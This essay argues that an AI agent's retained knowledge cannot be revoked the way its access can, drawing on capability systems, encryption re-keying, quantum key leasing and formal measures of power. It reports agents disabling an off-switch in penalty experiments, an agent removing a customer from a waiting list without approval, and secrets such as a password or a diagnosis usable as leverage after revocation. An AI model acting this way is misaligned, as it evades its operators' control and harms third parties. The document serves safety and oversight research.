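# Why an AI agent's knowledge cannot be revoked like its access

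## Access, knowledge and an agent's power

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Its operator, the person or organisation that sets it to work, gives it permissions and can withdraw them. Withdrawing access to a mailbox stops the agent from opening it in future but does not remove what the agent has already read there. An operator who wants to remove that information needs other methods.

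An agent works in a loop. The program around the language model gives it a list of tools. The model requests one, such as a search of the inbox for invoices, and the program runs it and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next request. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) expect companies to use agents for everyday office work like managing calendars and drafting policy documents, and note that this will require access to several data sources at once. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

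### What an operator grants and takes back

An operator can grant an agent credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to another system that the agent may use it. The operator can also grant tools for sending mail, running code or changing records; a budget of money and computing time; and read access to files, messages and databases. Access means the current ability to read a source or use a tool. Revocation means withdrawing access or authority that the operator granted earlier.

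An agent's power is the range of outcomes it can bring about, regardless of what it intends or what anyone has allowed. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define the narrower notion of authority as the resources an agent may access and the effects it may produce. In one of their examples, a user allows an agent to send a summary to one person, Alice, but the system issues a credential that amounts to a general permission to send mail. The agent therefore has the power to email anyone, although its authority covers only Alice. Theorists have also tried to treat power mathematically, and Thorstad (2024) examines one family of their results in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

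The privileges given to AI agents "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce", according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In one scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of that access, and starts changing contracts and approving payments.

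If an agent's privileges set the risk, taking them away should lower it, and several proposals build on that idea. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would automatically revoke an agent's access rights when it stops meeting set measures of trust. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls for permanently removing an agent's identity and entitlements, because the agent may keep its registration and trust relationships after a session ends. It describes this removal as a "foundational pillar of safety and trust". For Surapani and colleagues, the reason for such controls is that a person should be able to hand over a bounded task, step in while the work is running, and contest the result afterwards.

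Revocation is attractive because it does not need the agent's cooperation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) relies on this in proposing a contractual "kill switch" for agents. Once the other parties know that a credential is void, they refuse it, so an agent that keeps running still cannot complete the transaction. The refusal happens in the bank's system or the mail server, so it works even when an attacker controls the agent. Retained knowledge, meaning information that an agent can still use after its access to the source has ended, is on the agent's side, where the mail server can no longer control a message it has delivered.

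### Lent objects and shared information

When an agent reads a message, the mail server sends it a copy of the text and keeps the original. The agent therefore has nothing to return, unlike a contractor who borrows a company's van and no longer has it after bringing it back. Permission to read is in effect permission to copy, and withdrawing it only prevents further copying.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, observed that the owner of a piece of information cannot simply sell it on the open market, because any one buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and so break the monopoly. Buyers also cannot judge what the information is worth before they have it. Arrow thought the law could only partly help, because using information productively tends to reveal it, employees carry it from firm to firm, and an item of information is very hard to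 define precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. An operator who wants to remove a takeover price from an AI agent's records faces the same problem of definition, and has to decide whether "about a fifth above the market" counts as the price.

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, distinguished two properties of goods. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Rivalry is a technological property of the good, while excludability also depends on law and on devices such as encryption. A van is rival and excludable, whereas a turbine blade design is non-rival and only partly excludable. A companion paper, *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (1990), used examples from the newspaper. In one, two former Du Pont employees had demanded $10 million and threatened to reveal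 how the company made Lycra. Du Pont could still make Lycra by the same process. Romer pointed out that such thefts were odd because the victims "were not deprived of the use" of what the thieves took.

In Romer's terms, revocation excludes the agent from the source. That would be enough for a rival good such as a van, because whoever has the van can keep everyone else from using it. Information is non-rival, so the owner's control of the source does not stop the agent from using a copy it already has. Excluding the agent from that copy takes a separate act aimed at the copy.

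Companies face a similar problem when employees resign, and they accept it. Agents differ from employees in two ways, one that makes the problem worse and one that makes it easier. The first is that their knowledge is easier to copy. Romer contrasted a design with a skill such as the ability to add. A skill is tied to one person, who can be in only one place, and teaching it to a second person takes as much work as teaching it to the first. What an agent has read is closer to a design, because it is text that can be copied into a file, a message or a second agent with almost no effort.

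The other difference favours the operator, who may be able to open, overwrite and delete the records that software keeps. In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*, a letter of August 1813, Jefferson wrote that once someone divulges an idea, the receiver "cannot dispossess himself of it". That is true of people, but not necessarily of software. Non-rivalry therefore does not prove that an agent's knowledge is permanent. It does mean that taking the knowledge back would require finding and destroying every copy on the agent's side, with no returned object to confirm that the job is finished.

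### The office agent

Suppose a company gives an agent read access to a mailbox and a file store for one week so that it can work through a backlog of correspondence. During the week the agent reads a database password that somebody once sent by email, the date and price of a planned takeover, a report of an unpatched flaw in a payment server, and a letter that mentions an employee's diagnosis. On Friday the operator withdraws the access. Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* how withdrawal can fail, for instance when a queued job runs after its credential is no longer valid. But even if the withdrawal works perfectly, the agent still knows the four secrets.

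Revoking the agent's access still protects a lot of information. The agent cannot read mail that arrives on Saturday, open files it hadn't reached, or go back to check a detail it didn't note down. If the buyer raises its offer the following week, the agent knows only the old price. If the mailbox holds ten years of messages, the agent may have read only a small part of them in a week, and it can no longer open the rest.

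The operator has not recovered the four secrets. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that revoking access to a data source can block future reads, but information the workflow has already stored needs separate controls, and revocation cannot recall information that has reached an outside recipient.

The secrets add to the agent's power in different ways. The password may open a database that nobody gave the agent permission to use, so the agent could still get into it after the operator revokes all the access it granted. Before the takeover is announced, the price is worth money to anyone who can trade on it or tip off someone who can. An agent with a network connection to the payment server could use the flaw to break in. The diagnosis gives the agent leverage over a person, and unlike the price, it has no scheduled announcement that will end its usefulness.

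Using any of these also requires some means, such as a login page, a trading account or a channel for sending messages, so an agent that has lost every tool can do nothing with them. But operators will often want to withdraw one grant and keep using the agent for something else, which can leave the means in place. Even an agent with no bad intentions might paste the password into a report by mistake, or an attacker might take it over a month later and ask what it remembers.

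The right test of a revocation is therefore to compare the agent's power with the power it would have had without the grant. Revocability is the degree to which an operator can return the agent to that level of power. A revocation can leave the agent with no permissions on Friday evening and still fail this test in four ways.

### Wentworth on reversible actions

One common idea for making AI safer is to restrict it to actions that somebody can undo. A case that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described in August shows the appeal. An agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user had asked for. The user had not explicitly approved this step, and the agent could not reverse it.

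In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that limiting an AI to reversible actions fails because "sharing information is irreversible". In his scenario, somebody asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The design works, and the owner shares the plans online without thinking to ask whether the generator could easily become a bomb. It could, and people will sooner or later find that out. No step looked dangerous, but publishing the plans could not be undone. Wentworth added that forbidding the AI to share information would not solve the problem, because it could then do very little. A rule that permits only reversible actions must therefore either forbid nearly everything useful or make an exception for sharing information, even though sharing it can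 cause the harm.

Readers on the forum disputed what the story shows. One called it a problem of misuse, in which a dangerous technology becomes available to everyone, and thought the remedies would be to control who can obtain a model and what it can do. That may be right about the remedies, but it doesn't answer the point about irreversibility. A stronger objection was that a builder needs more than a design. The reader who raised it said that a truck driver once built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources as a hobby, yet such bombs have not become common because a builder must still obtain the material and hide the work. Releasing information may therefore be irreversible without making harm inevitable.

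Wentworth was writing about what an AI tells people, whereas the question with the office agent is what people have told the AI. Half of the argument still applies fully, because an agent that isn't allowed to read anything can't do office work. The other half, about irreversibility, applies less surely. Plans on the internet end up with strangers, and nobody can make them delete their copies, but the agent's copies may all be in stores that the operator controls. Once the agent passes the secret to a person or to another company's service, the operator loses that control and Wentworth's point about irreversibility applies fully too.

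### Existing, reachable and useful

Asking whether the agent "still has" the password on Friday evening could mean asking whether a copy exists, whether the agent can reach it, or whether it is useful to the agent. Any of these can change without the others. For example, a backup in a locked archive may hold the agent's notes from the week, including the password, but the agent cannot reach them unless somebody restores the backup. If the operator changes the database password, the agent may still be able to repeat the old one but would gain nothing from it. Similarly, the takeover price loses its trading value once the whole market knows it.

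An agent can also keep using records that their owner believes are no longer in use. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems that agents use to keep facts from one session to the next. Such systems often mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it, and none of the five enforced the mark by default. Wherever the retrieval step had access to the mark, the system still returned the revoked fact and ranked it above its replacement, and agents then acted on it unsafely. The tests used old policies rather than secrets, but an operator who relied on the mark to revoke a password would make the same mistake.

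How much an operator has to do depends on the secret. Making the old password useless is enough, since stray copies then hardly matter. The diagnosis can't be made useless in this way because it stays true and private, so the operator can only try to put it out of the agent's reach or destroy the copies.

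## What withdrawing a permission removes

Withdrawing permission is the obvious first step in putting something out of an agent's reach, and computer scientists have studied it for more than fifty years. In most of their designs, the owner controls an intermediary between the user and the data, such as a server that checks requests or a program that forwards them. The owner revokes access by changing the intermediary.

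### The caretaker

Most operating systems keep a list of the accounts that may open each file, and an administrator revokes access by deleting a name from the list. Capability systems instead give a program a capability, which is an unforgeable reference to a resource that also carries permission to use it. Delegation is easy because a program can hand a helper exactly the capability a job requires. Revocation looks hard, though, because only the holder can remove a capability, and for years some researchers wrote that capability systems could not revoke access at all.

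*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) refutes the claim that capabilities cannot be revoked. Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use a resource called Carol for a limited time. She creates a forwarder and a revoker, gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the revoker. Bob sends requests to the forwarder as if it were Carol, and it passes them on to her. To end Bob's access, Alice invokes the revoker, which cuts the forwarder's link to Carol. Bob still has his capability, but it no longer reaches Carol. If he has passed it on to Ted, Ted loses access at the same moment, because Bob only ever had the forwarder to give him.

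The method goes back to Redell's 1974 thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, which discusses the conflict between distributing access freely and revoking it later. Almost thirty years later, in *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro call the forwarder a caretaker and implement the mechanism in about ten lines of code. The caretaker shares a variable named "target" with a second object, the revoker. The caretaker passes each message to whatever "target" points to, which at first is Carol, until the revoker sets "target" to null. An operator could put a caretaker between the office agent and the mailbox, and on Friday one instruction would cut off the agent and every helper it had given access.

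The result covers access to objects, which a program can reach only through a reference. Miller and Shapiro treat data such as numbers separately, describing access to data as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". This means that a program that can work out a number has it, even if the number is somebody's private key. The text of an email is also data. It passes through the caretaker to the agent as a reply, and setting "target" to null on Friday has no effect on a reply that arrived on Tuesday. The simple caretaker also fails if Carol ever includes a direct reference to herself in a reply, because Bob can then bypass it.

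Miller, Yee and Shapiro concede that access is irrevocable in a model where capabilities are like door keys that anyone can copy and hand to others. They reject that model as a description of real capability systems, but it describes the database password in the agent's mailbox well.

Capability systems offer one protection that still works after a program has learned a secret. Miller and Shapiro compare it to a pocket calculator from an untrusted manufacturer, which is safe to use with financial data because it has no wires coming out of it. Similarly, a customer can start an untrusted program in an environment she has set up herself, with no connections except those she provides. The program may then know a secret but has no open channel for passing it on. The argument doesn't cover hidden channels, such as signals in the timing of a program's actions, or a program that was already running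 elsewhere with its own connections. An agent that answers mail also needs at least one outside connection, which it could use to pass on what it knows.

### Encrypted files and old keys

A caretaker is only as reliable as the machine that runs it. Organisations that store files on somebody else's servers may not trust those servers to refuse a request, so they encrypt the files and give the key to the people who may read them. O'Whielacronx (2011) wrote in *revocation of read-access to an immutable file*, a message to the mailing list of the Tahoe-LAFS storage system, that "we can't un-give the decryption key". The owner can ask the servers to delete the encrypted file, but one of them may be offline, or controlled by an attacker who only pretends to comply. The reader may also run a script that downloads every file as soon as its key arrives. If the deletion succeeds, all the other readers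 lose access too.

The alternative is to encrypt the file again under a new key and give that key to everyone except the person who has lost access. Kallahalla, Riedel and colleagues (2003), in *Plutus*, considered how much work this takes in a file system designed for untrusted servers. Seven months of logs from MIT recorded 29,203 removals of individual users from access lists, or nearly 140 a day. Re-encrypting immediately after each removal, which cryptographers call active revocation, means processing every affected file and distributing new keys each time.

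Plutus uses lazy revocation, an idea from an earlier system, Cepheus. When an owner revokes a reader's access, the existing files stay as they are. The next time somebody changes a file, the system encrypts the new version under a key that the former reader doesn't have. Until then, he can still open the old version with the old key if he can get the file from the server. Kallahalla and colleagues saw no significant loss of security in this, because he "could have copied the data onto floppy disks" while he was still authorised. Plutus links the keys mathematically so that the remaining readers don't have to keep a growing collection of them. Anyone with the newest key can calculate the older ones, but only the owner can calculate the next.

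Two years later, *Lazy Revocation in Cryptographic File Systems*, by Backes, Cachin and Oprea, formally defined what such a system must achieve. The paper divides time into intervals, with a new one starting at each revocation, and considers an attacker who collects the keys for every interval up to a point of his choosing. He then submits two messages and receives one of them encrypted under the next interval's key. The system is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do much better than guessing which one he received. Since the attacker starts with all the old keys, the definition does not cover anything encrypted before the revocation.

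The floppy-disk argument assumes that a person has read everything he could have read. That is a cautious assumption for an owner estimating the damage, but a poor reason to leave files unprotected. In 2012, Sahai, Seyalioglu and Waters answered the argument in *Dynamic Credentials and Ciphertext Delegation for Attribute-Based Encryption* with the example of a dismissed employee who keeps his old key and breaks into the company's database to decrypt every file he was once entitled to see. While he worked there, he may have opened only the files he needed, perhaps because access logs would have exposed a mass download. Under lazy revocation, the files he never opened stay readable with his old key until someone edits them.

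Sahai and colleagues' method lets the storage server shut out the dismissed employee without being able to read the files itself. In attribute-based encryption, a key opens a file only if the file's labels match the key's rules. The method adds a time to each encrypted file, so that opening it also requires a key update from that time or later. A central authority broadcasts these updates in a form that revoked users cannot use. The server regularly moves the time on all stored files forward, which makes the dismissed employee's last update too old to open any of them. The server needs only public information for this step and doesn't need a list of who was dismissed.

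Re-encryption helps when the user had permission to read a file but had not yet read it. It has to replace the old ciphertext (the encrypted file) everywhere, because an attacker who copied it earlier can still open that copy with the old key.

An ordinary mail server already protects the messages the office agent hasn't opened. If the operator had instead given the agent a decryption key for the whole archive, every message would be at risk until the server re-encrypted it. A log of the agent's tool requests would at least show the operator which messages the agent had opened.

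### Tasks that continue after revocation

Withdrawal itself is harder to complete with agents. During its week of access, the office agent might schedule an export of contracts for Saturday, hand part of the backlog to a second agent and leave a request in another company's queue. All three can continue after the operator has cancelled the agent's task, stopped its process and revoked its token. Zhu and Wang's protocol for long-running agents is designed to stop work that continues in these ways.

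The protocol first marks the original grant as retired in a central ledger, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service that might still act on the grant then installs a barrier, which Zhu and Wang call a fence, and refuses any later action that relies on the grant. The services also have to account for requests in transit, because two services can both correctly report empty queues while a message is travelling between them. An agent that also has permission from somebody else may continue, but only after a new authorisation that doesn't depend on the retired grant.

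The protocol returns one of three verdicts: the grant can no longer cause any new action, something is still live, or there isn't enough evidence to say. A timeout never counts as success, and if a service offers no way of checking, the verdict is that there isn't enough evidence. In tests, a scheduled action still went through when the operator had only cancelled the task or only retired the grant, but it was refused in the runs with fences.

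This guarantee covers future actions and holds only if the operator's list of services is complete. Zhu and Wang expressly exclude "erasure of information already observed" from it. The protocol can still limit what an agent learns. If Saturday's export ran, it could give the agent contracts it had not seen by Friday, and a fence at the file store would prevent that.

To determine which of the remaining tasks should stop, a system needs a record of where each permission came from. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a data export shortly before its organisation revokes the permission of the agent's manager. If the agent's own permission came only through the manager, the export must not run. If the organisation had also granted it directly, the export may still run. Before the revocation, a record of current permissions looks the same in both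 cases.

Choi and colleagues proved that a system can have a very large number of these hidden differences. Suppose an organisation gives a permission to one agent, which passes it to a second, and so on down a line of N agents. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible extra grants that skip at least one agent in the line. None of them changes who has permission today, but each can determine whether an agent keeps its permission after later revocations. With ten agents, the system has to store 45 yes-or-no facts that the list of current permissions doesn't show.

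In another test, four open-weight language models were given pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. With only a short extract of the event history, the models got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When they also received a trusted decision for each case, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. These results are a good reason to keep both the record of events and the decision outside the model.

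Such a record guarantees a correct decision about the next request. The formal model has three operations, grant, revoke and use, and a valid use leaves the recorded grants unchanged. In the model, an agent that has read the mailbox a thousand times is therefore in the same state as one with the same grants that has never opened it. A system could decide every request correctly without holding any information about what an agent knows.

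When an agent modifies or copies itself, the authorization system needs a rule for which successors inherit its permissions. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for this. If an agent that may spend 100 units produces two successors and each inherits the full grant, together they can spend 200. The protocol makes them divide whatever is left of the original budget instead. When a new version replaces an old one, the protocol disables the old version and activates the new one in a single step, so the two can never act at the same time. Revoking an agent's grant also stops its descendants the next time they request a protected action, even if they were offline when the grant was revoked. An operator may restore an earlier version of the agent's software, but the restored agent counts as new and does not get back spent money or revoked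 permissions. A prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases and passed 16 tests in which the system crashed partway through.

These guarantees apply to actions that pass through registered checkpoints, and information can't be split like a budget. Two successors can have 50 units each, but if both inherit the original agent's notes, both have the whole database password. Checkpoints can prevent some uses of what the agents know, because the description of a requested action can include where the data came from and where it is going. A checkpoint could, for example, block a request to send the diagnosis to an outside address, but only if the recorded origin is correct.

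### Quantum keys

The owner of an ordinary digital key cannot verify that a former user has deleted it. Ananth, Mutreja and Poremba (2025) explain in *Revocable Encryption, Programs, and More* that a revocable key therefore has to be a quantum state. If the key were a string of bits, a dishonest holder "could always maintain a secret copy" while pretending to have erased everything. The no-cloning theorem rules out a general method for copying an unknown quantum state, which makes it possible to lend out a key and check that the borrower has given it up.

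*A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (Kitagawa, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager who lends a deputy the power to sign for her while she is on holiday. With an ordinary key, she would have to create a new one when she returns and send new verification data to everyone who checks her signatures. With a quantum key, she asks the deputy to delete it and checks the certificate he sends back.

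Cryptographers define the security of such a scheme as a game between the owner and a dishonest borrower. For a decryption key, the borrower first receives the key and does whatever he likes with it. The owner then asks him to delete it and produce a certificate. If the certificate fails her check, he loses. If it passes, she encrypts a new random message and sends it to him. In the stricter version of the game, she also reveals the secret information she used to check the certificate. The borrower wins if he can work out the message. The scheme is secure if no strategy that is feasible on a quantum computer gives him more than a negligible chance of winning.

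*Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption* (Xu and Takeuchi, 2026) describes how a borrower can prove that he has deleted a leased key. The key consists of many parts, and the information needed for decryption can be read only with one kind of measurement. To produce the proof, the borrower has to measure every part in a different, incompatible way, which destroys that information. The owner has secretly prepared some of the parts as tests and knows what an honest measurement of them should show. Since the borrower doesn't know which parts are tests, he can't safely skip any.

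Even a perfect scheme of this kind removes only the borrower's ability to decrypt. The game tests him on a message that the owner encrypts after the deletion, and it doesn't prevent him from keeping notes on the messages he read earlier.

Quantum methods can also protect the encrypted data itself. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) distinguishes key leasing, which revokes the ability to compute something, from certified deletion, which revokes access to secret data. In Kalai and Raizes's *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026), a server stores a client's encrypted data as a quantum state. The client can later ask the server to delete the data and verify the deletion. The data then stays hidden even if the decryption key leaks. This closes a gap in the scheme of Sahai and colleagues, where an attacker could have saved the old ciphertext.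 But it too cannot protect data that someone on the server's side decrypted before the deletion.

Practical use of quantum keys is still a long way off, and one reason is noise. According to Xu and Takeuchi, errors in the owner's quantum computer and in the communication channel are an obstacle for all the earlier key-leasing schemes. The owner can't just make the check more lenient, because a dishonest borrower can exploit that. Suppose each part of the key is enough to decrypt a one-bit message, and the owner accepts one wrong answer in the certificate. The borrower can then keep one part, guess the answer for it, pass the check and go on decrypting. Xu and Takeuchi's scheme avoids this problem, and in their worked example the check still works when errors affect up to about 2% of the parts. The scheme is a mathematical design, and its most secure version encrypts only one bit at a time,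 so the key must grow with the length of the message.

In another scheme, by Kitagawa and colleagues, the owner needs only an ordinary computer, but the borrower still needs a quantum one, and Xu and Takeuchi expect the calculations behind such schemes to be hard for current experiments. Ananth and colleagues point out that earlier revocable schemes become completely insecure if the recipient gets many identical copies of the quantum state. So far they can fix this only in an idealised setting, where the attacker may query a decryption device after returning the copies but never sees the secret key inside it. An office agent could use a leased key only if it had access to a quantum computer that could store the key for a week and carry out every decryption.

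## How retained knowledge counts in measures of power

To compare an agent's power after a revocation with the power it would have had without the grant, we need a measure of power. AI safety researchers have proposed several. Most model the world as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model with a fixed set of states. The agent always sees the current state, and each action leads to a next state with fixed probabilities. These measures must be changed before they can count a secret, because a secret is something the agent doesn't see.

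### Average value over many goals

In a Markov decision process, a reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, which they call POWER, is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, R) − R(s)]

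Here s is the agent's current state, and R is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution the analyst chooses. V(s, R) is the total reward the agent can expect from s onwards if it follows the best policy for R, with later rewards counting for less according to the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over it. E is the average over all the reward functions, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

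Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can choose between staying and moving permanently to a second state, its POWER is 2/3, because the better of two random numbers averages 2/3. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. They cautioned that many real tasks are only partly observable and that trained policies are rarely optimal.

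### Penalties for side effects

Two related measures are penalties that a designer subtracts from an agent's reward, so that the agent does its task without disrupting everything around it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with how easily an agent can get from state x to state y:

Reach(x, y) = max E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the journey takes, and "max" means that the agent follows the policy that gives the highest average. Reach is 1 if the agent is already at y, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if it needs some time. The relative reachability penalty is then:

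Penalty = (1/n) × Σ max(Reach(b, y) − Reach(x, y), 0)

In this formula, x is the current state, b is a baseline state, and the sum Σ runs over all n states y. The final "max" replaces negative numbers with zero, so only states that have become harder to reach add to the penalty. An agent gets a larger penalty for pushing a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, than for pushing it along a wall.

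If the baseline b is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything irreversibly. In one test environment, such an agent took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. If b is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, an agent tasked with rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that one step.

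Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same baseline for attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q(s, a, Rᵢ) − Q(s, ∅, Rᵢ)|

Here a is the action, ∅ is doing nothing, and Rᵢ is the i-th auxiliary goal. Q(s, a, Rᵢ) is the total reward the agent could collect under that goal if it took action a now and acted optimally afterwards. The agent's reward for its real task becomes R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s). The designer sets λ, the weight of the penalty. Scale(s) is the sum of the auxiliary values after doing nothing, and dividing by it cancels the units. The auxiliary goals need not resemble what the designer wants. In Turner's small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

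The vertical bars mean that the formula penalizes gains as much as losses. Turner included gains to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent that hides from its operators can pursue almost any goal better than it could if they switched it off, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding. In a test with an off-switch, agents with relative reachability or a losses-only version of Turner's penalty disabled the switch, while agents with the full version left it alone. Learning a secret is also a gain, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to it either.

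### The policy that already knows the password

Under all three measures, as defined above, the agent follows the best policy for the actual state of the world. If a safe in that world has the code 7291, the best policy for opening it is to dial 7291, so V is the value of that policy whether or not the agent has seen the code. POWER is therefore the same before and after the agent reads the code. Changing the code does not affect POWER either, because the best policy for the new state is to dial the new code.

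Turner and colleagues noticed the difficulty. They wrote that a person has some policy that buys the winning lottery ticket, but that it seems wrong to conclude that the person has the power to win. They proposed a variant of POWER that replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows about. They illustrated it with an environment that has five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding a particular action for each among an astronomically large number. If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2. Once it has learned the way to the three easy states it scores 3/4, and once it has also learned the two hidden actions it scores 5/6. Learning these actions, which work like passwords, therefore increases the agent's power as this variant measures it.

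The variant keeps the agent's knowledge outside the state, in a separate function that the analyst has to supply. The state must include the agent's beliefs if the analyst wants to track how power changes as the agent reads something, loses access and perhaps forgets. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) does this for worlds that nobody can fully observe. Each participant remembers everything it has observed so far, in order, and uses that memory to work out how likely each state of the world is. Its choices can depend only on that memory. In a model like this, an agent can deliberately dial 7291 only if something it has observed indicates that number.

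Heitzig and Potham measure the power of people, which they want AI systems to increase, but one of their examples shows how much information can matter to any such measure. A robot can do task A or task B, and a person can press one of two buttons. If the robot announces which button leads to which task, a perfectly rational person can reliably get either one, but if it keeps its plan secret, the person can only guess. With the setting used in their experiments, the person's power is 1 bit with the announcement and −1 bit without it, although the robot responds to the buttons the same way in both cases.

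### Retained power and the safe

With beliefs in the state, it is possible to define the part of an agent's power that comes from retained knowledge. The following definition and calculations are illustrations. Compare the agent with its never-exposed twin, an otherwise identical agent that never read the secret:

Retained power = V(no access, knowledge) − V(no access, no knowledge)

The first term is the best value the agent can achieve, using what it remembers, after the operator revokes its access to the source. The second is the best value its twin can achieve with the same remaining permissions. Both terms are averages over everything the secret might have been. A convenient measure of value is the probability of attaining a given goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses a discounted version of that probability and describes it as a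 hybrid of reachability and attainable utility.

Suppose a safe has a four-digit code and locks permanently after three wrong tries. The code is on a note that the agent may read for a limited time, and anyone in the room can use the keypad. There are 10,000 possible codes, so without the note the agent opens the safe with probability 3 in 10,000. After the agent reads the note, the probability rises to 1, and it stays there when the operator takes the note away. The agent's retained power is then 1 − 0.0003, or 0.9997. If the operator then sets a new random code, the probability returns to 3 in 10,000 and retained power falls to zero.

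The table compares this with three other ways of counting. It assumes that both penalties use a model that includes the agent's beliefs, that the only auxiliary goal is to open the safe, and that the agent reads the note at the last moment before the operator takes it away. It leaves out discounting.

| Event | Chance of opening the safe without looking at the note | Permissions to read the note | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty |
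|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator grants access | 3 in 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent reads the code | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9997 |
| Operator revokes access | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operator changes the code | 3 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of permissions falls to zero at revocation, even though the agent can still open the safe on its first try. It stays at zero when the new code removes that ability. Relative reachability does not capture the agent's knowledge of the code, because that knowledge makes an open safe easier to reach and the formula counts gains in reachability as zero. Krakovna and colleagues mention that a designer could count these gains too, in which case reading the code would add to the penalty.

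If the penalty also treats the agent's memory as part of the state to be preserved, relative reachability records a loss when the agent reads the note, because an agent that never forgets can't return to a state in which it hasn't read it. But it would record the same kind of loss if the note were a lunch menu, so the operator could learn from it only that the agent had learned something, not whether that knowledge was dangerous.

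Attainable utility preservation measures the gain correctly, but only because the agent reads the note at the last moment. If the note will still be there at the next step, an agent that waits can read it then and open the safe one step later. With Turner's default discount rate of 0.996, the penalty for reading it immediately is about 0.004. Turner noticed a similar weakness with delayed effects and proposed comparing the two choices after several more steps of inaction. His planning agents looked ahead to the ninth step. That works if access is revoked within nine steps, but an office agent that reads a password on Monday and loses access on Friday may take thousands of steps in between.

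The penalties also apply only to what the agent does. When the operator grants or revokes access, the change is the same whether the agent acts or waits, so it adds nothing to the penalty. Adding up the penalties therefore doesn't give the operator a running total of the agent's power, but the operator can recalculate retained power after each event.

Retained power depends on the circumstances as well as on the secret. If the safe allowed 10,000 tries, the twin would eventually open it too, and knowing the code would only save time. Retained power also depends on which goals are counted. If only one goal in a thousand involves the safe, retained power averaged over all of them, as in POWER, is about 0.001. An operator worried about a particular secret should look at the goals for which it makes the most difference, since an average can hide them.

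### Knowledge can be ignored

An agent has perfect recall if it never loses a distinction it could once draw. If it could tell on Tuesday that the code was 7291 and not 7292, it can still tell on Saturday. The memories in Heitzig and Potham's model have this property because each new observation is added to the end of the earlier ones and none are removed.

With perfect recall, retained power is never negative. For any goal, the agent that has read the secret can ignore it and follow the twin's best policy, so it can do at least as well as the twin. If the secret is useful for that goal, the agent can do better. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses this argument to show that free information never shrinks the range of results an agent can bring about, and relates it to a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1966. Good's theorem states that free information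 never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

The result holds on average, so a particular piece of knowledge can still lower an agent's chance of success. Suppose the operator secretly changes the safe's code and never reuses the old one. An agent that trusts its memory wastes its first try, which leaves it with a chance of about 2 in 10,000, slightly worse than its twin's. The result also depends on the assumption that nobody reacts to what the agent knows. If the operator finds out that the agent has read the code, they may remove the keypad, and the agent would have been better off not reading the code. Finally, a language model may fail to ignore a distracting document, even though a policy that ignores it exists.

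Real agents often lose information, so assuming perfect recall overstates what many of them keep. The assumption is still sensible for an operator who can't check what the agent has forgotten, but it would fail for an agent with technology that let it commit to forgetting.

### The incentive to read early

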